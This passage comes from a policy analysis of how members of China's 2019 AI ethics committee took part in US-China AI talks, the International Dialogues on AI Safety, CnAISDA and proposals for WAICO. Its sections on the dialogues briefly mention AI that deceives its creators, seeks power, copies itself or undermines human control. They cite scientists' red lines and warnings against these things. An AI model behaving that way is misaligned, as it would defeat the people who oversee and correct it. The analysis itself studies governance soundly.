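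It is less certain whether WAICO will become a serious alternative. Some speakers at the Brookings discussion considered it to be for show, without clear commitments, and one speaker suggested that China had done more for other countries by releasing open AI models than through diplomacy. Others worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, would divide the world into two camps. The division isn't complete so far, as Kazakhstan joined both within a few weeks.

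Reports of the signing mention no role for the Committee. Xue has published proposals for WAICO, but the officials who announced and signed for it were the premier, the president and the foreign minister.

### Talks with the United States

The first official Chinese-American talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, gave China an obvious opportunity to use its scientists. The White House official Tarun Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the result a "mismatch". Zeng or another technical member of the Committee could have helped to correct it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests why Beijing may not have wanted this. China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the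 wider relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Asia Society described this as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years passed without another official dialogue.

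President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as the Foreign Ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in New York on 20 September as part of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China's Commerce Ministry called the round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

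This arrangement put the talks further from the Committee than before. The science ministry had led for China at Bletchley and played a supporting role in Geneva, but in New York a vice premier responsible for the economy led. Science ministry officials may have attended, but public accounts of the meeting list only the leading negotiators.

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Their statements were nearly identical. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026". The White House promised it "by November", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and called the subject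 "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI.

Neither announcement explained what would count as an incident. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, took up the question in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). It argued that the two sides should first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The account's unnamed contacts included people close to the Chinese negotiators and leading participants in Track II dialogue. This is some evidence that Chinese commentators close to the state listen to the Track II experts, but it doesn't show that any of those experts belonged to the Committee.

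On 10 November Bessent described an American version of the agenda to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is an American official's description of a conversation, not a published text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)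 reported a wider agreement on safety but did not make clear what the guardrails would be. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the differences between the two leaders. Washington had also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that week.

The Shenzhen understanding's emphasis on human control has a much closer precedent in Lima than in the Committee's 2021 Ethical Norms, though it may sound like them. The understanding concerns armed forces, which the Norms do not address because they are about the people who build, supply and use AI. China had held a separate position on military AI since 2021. Wang Yi had also used similar language about human control in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

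It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the promised November exchange. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next round as due that month. If the talks reach the testing of models before release, China will need people who know how to do it, such as the Committee's Zhou Bowen at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. So far, the Chinese figures named in connection with the new dialogue have been political leaders and trade officials.

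## What Committee members have said and signed outside government

Committee members are much easier to find in unofficial settings than in official talks. Since 2023, at least five of the original seven have taken part in meetings with Western scientists on extreme risks from AI, and the statements from those meetings go far beyond what China's diplomats have called for. These statements are better evidence of what members will support publicly under their own names than of what they tell their government.

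### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Most of these meetings were part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. Neither Yao, the leading Chinese convener, nor Zhang was on the 2019 Committee, so its members joined a project that other Chinese scientists had helped start.

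Each meeting produces a joint statement, and outsiders cannot tell who proposed which sentence in it. In Beijing and Venice, the participants spent the first day discussing technical and policy questions and writing down what they agreed on, then took the text to officials or former officials on the second day. In London, they drafted and signed their statement over three days.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Xi announced the 2023 Initiative on the day the meeting opened, so the Initiative can't have borrowed from the meeting's statement. The signatories asked for an international process to coordinate policy on advanced AI. They also saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", according to the text that CHAI, Russell's research centre,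 published as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists were more specific and proposed red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They then presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account, and they did not name any of the officials.

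The Venice meeting that September focused more on enforcing such limits. Participants called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international agreements on emergencies, fuller safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify what companies and states claim about their systems. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed deception and argued that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety testing and an international body to help set verifiable red lines. They met senior Chinese officials afterwards, as they had in Beijing.

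The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, dealt with more immediate dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration's main warning, that within a year criminals and other groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. In the full text, published in 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories also called for governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone. They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. This is probably where IDAIS is furthest from Chinese policy, which has promoted open-source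 AI since the 2023 Initiative.

The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show which Committee members took part in the first four meetings.

| Member | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Not listed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
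| Huang Tiejun | Not listed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Gao Qiqi | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Signed |
| Zhou Bowen | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Attended, not listed as signing |

Five out of seven is a high share for a committee chosen in 2019, before most governments paid attention to these risks. But none of the four who signed listed the Committee as an affiliation. Xue signed as a Tsinghua dean, Huang as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Gao as a professor at Fudan University. Zeng listed his seat on a UN advisory body along with his academic posts, so he did sometimes include advisory roles.

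It is harder to tell why Zhou did not sign. His Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the 2025 meeting, and two of its researchers signed the statement. He may have been cautious because of his position, but Wei Kai, who directs an AI institute within the industry ministry's research academy, did sign.

### Other work with Western researchers

Zeng was early to sign public warnings about AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He and Yao also signed NTI's *statement on biosecurity risks*, about the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. Zeng served on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report 2025, which Bengio led. Later that year, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh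 of the University of Cambridge launched AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI development and governance.

Xue came to the subject later and has written more about institutions. In May 2024 he, Yao and others published *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* in *Science*, warning of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. He was also the lead drafter of a paper, published by several Chinese institutions that July, that described AI safety as a global public good. The Oxford statement, which Xue did not sign, had used the same phrase in 2023, and the Venice statement used it two months after the paper. Xue seems to have brought an idea from the international discussion into a Chinese policy paper.

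Xue and Zeng spoke on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026, on a panel about existential risk convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor and founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Zeng told the panel that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. I-AIIG dates the panel to 30 April, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to the race for superintelligence, dates the video to 29 April in a memo.

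Xue's answers were more cautious. He said that international efforts were "fragmented", and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. Asked how China regulates AI, he said it had first set governance principles, then passed general laws on data and cybersecurity, then written rules for particular technologies as they appeared. He almost certainly meant the 2019 principles, but in the transcript from I-AIIG he did not mention that he had chaired the committee that wrote them.

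He also told the senators' audience that agile governance means officials should act quickly even if the first rules have gaps, work with companies instead of playing "cat and mouse", and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge would do, unless there is a clear danger to the public. He proposed that China and the United States work together on safety standards, safety technology and "protocols for emergencies".

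Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, was not on the 2019 Committee, but she led work that year on her own AI principles, which included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable. Her Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua has separately held a long series of talks with Brookings on AI and national security. She also signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

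### CnAISDA

Of the members' unofficial activities, those with the closest ties to the state were in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States had created new government bodies as their institutes, but China linked existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Zhou's laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research organisations under the industry ministry.

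Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that its main job was to represent China abroad. In June 2025 its website was only in English, and it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself. Several of its member institutions did, but the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear.

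Its name also varies with the audience. "Safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Xue and Zeng both helped to build the association. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in a speech at the UN that September he showed a slide mentioning a national research network with almost the same name as the association. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role at the time. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the Paris launch in February 2025. The association's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

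A proposal that CnAISDA shared at the launch combines the language of Chinese diplomacy with that of IDAIS. The proposal gives the UN the central role, and its call to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from using AI resembles a passage in the 2023 Initiative. But it also calls for scientific agreement on red lines. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which had been on the agenda at the IDAIS meeting in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese version is softer, calling for early warning about dangerous systems without using the word "thresholds".

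Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which department provided it, but thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission. They do not link CnAISDA's launch to the Committee, although some of the same people are involved in both.

### Xue's proposals of October 2026

Xue published two versions of his ideas for global AI governance in October 2026, a long one on 8 October through a provincial broadcaster's news service and a shorter one a week later in *Guangming Daily*. His main practical proposal is for countries to recognise each other's safety tests. Each major country tests advanced models in its own way, so nobody can compare one country's results with another's. Xue suggested that WAICO start with this because many countries already agree on the need and the politics are relatively manageable. In the 2023 Initiative,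 China called for risk-based testing, which is a smaller step than accepting another country's results.

In the longer version he also went further on institutions than Chinese officials usually do. He wrote that the UN was good at hearing all sides but lacked the resources and capacity to carry out decisions, and he doubted that its strict procedures could keep up with AI. He wanted different bodies to handle different problems, with "interface rules" for passing results between them, such as how a UN process would recognise a technical standard. He suggested that WAICO's first working groups should deal with AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control.

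A week later, Xue's version in *Guangming Daily*, a major Party newspaper, kept the mutual recognition of tests and his judgement that existing mechanisms had performed poorly. It left out the interface rules, the working groups and the specific criticism of the UN. The omissions may have been for length rather than for political reasons, but they brought the article closer to government policy.

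On human control, Xue repeated the official line almost word for word. Both articles call for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Xi had used the same list in Shanghai in July, and three of its four parts appeared in the account of a Politburo study session in April 2025. Xue may have helped to put these ideas into the official line before he repeated it in October.

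Xue is less clearly the source of the idea that China and the United States should notify each other of risks from frontier models. He predicted that such a mechanism would be a priority for the first round of talks, calling it technical enough to build basic trust. He seems to have written this before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, which he described as imminent. But *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported on the proposed alert system on 21 September, more than two weeks before Xue's article appeared. On Capitol Hill five months earlier, Xue had called for emergency protocols, though that idea is too general to trace to one speaker.

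Xue's tone also changes with his audience. In Washington he rejected the idea of an AI race and listed interests the two countries shared. In a July interview with the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily* (translated by Pekingnology, 2026), he said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States on AI governance and praised Xi's "vision and foresight". But he also warned that AI might enter a cycle of self-improvement without human engineers, a stage that "must be avoided". This warning closely matches one of the red lines he had signed in Beijing two years earlier.

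### How much influence the experts have

Singer and colleagues saw signs that the group behind CnAISDA was reaching the leadership. Two months after the launch, the Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. China's ambassador to Washington had recently compared AI to Pandora's box. The timing is consistent with the experts' influence, but both statements could also have been ordinary reactions to a year of rapid progress in AI, and the researchers had no direct evidence that the experts had influenced either one. They attributed the state's support mainly to Beijing's desire for a place in international discussions.

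They also proposed treating the Shanghai conference of July 2025 as a test of how seriously China's leaders took frontier risks and whether concrete commitments would follow. The result was weak by that standard, since safety was a minor part of that month's Action Plan. The 2026 conference was better for the experts because Xi himself spoke about preventing loss of control.

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful. It collects statements by Xi, other leaders, diplomats, Xue and Zeng as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The quotations are good evidence that Chinese leaders discuss the risks of AI. But the memo leaves out discouraging evidence, such as China's decision not to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. It also puts professors' warnings of extinction beside the much milder words of officials, though Zeng's fears about superintelligence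 are evidence only of his own views.

Sheehan warned in 2026 that the experts who are best connected abroad often lack power at home. If that is true here, foreigners may overestimate Xue's and Zeng's influence because these are the people they meet. The lists of signatories record only who was willing to sign, so they can't show whom ministers listen to.

The best reply to sceptics is that advisers can influence policy without holding power. IDAIS participants twice put their proposals directly to senior Chinese officials, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* describes China's delegation to Bletchley Park as a group of academics led by a vice-minister. These examples show more access to officials than sceptics might expect, but they don't show that any official changed policy as a result.

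There is some evidence of an effect on companies. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic set of commitments produced by an industry alliance under China's industry ministry. Singer and colleagues treat this as a victory for the experts who had argued for AI safety in China. The commitments are voluntary, and the ministry that guided them was not the one responsible for the Committee.
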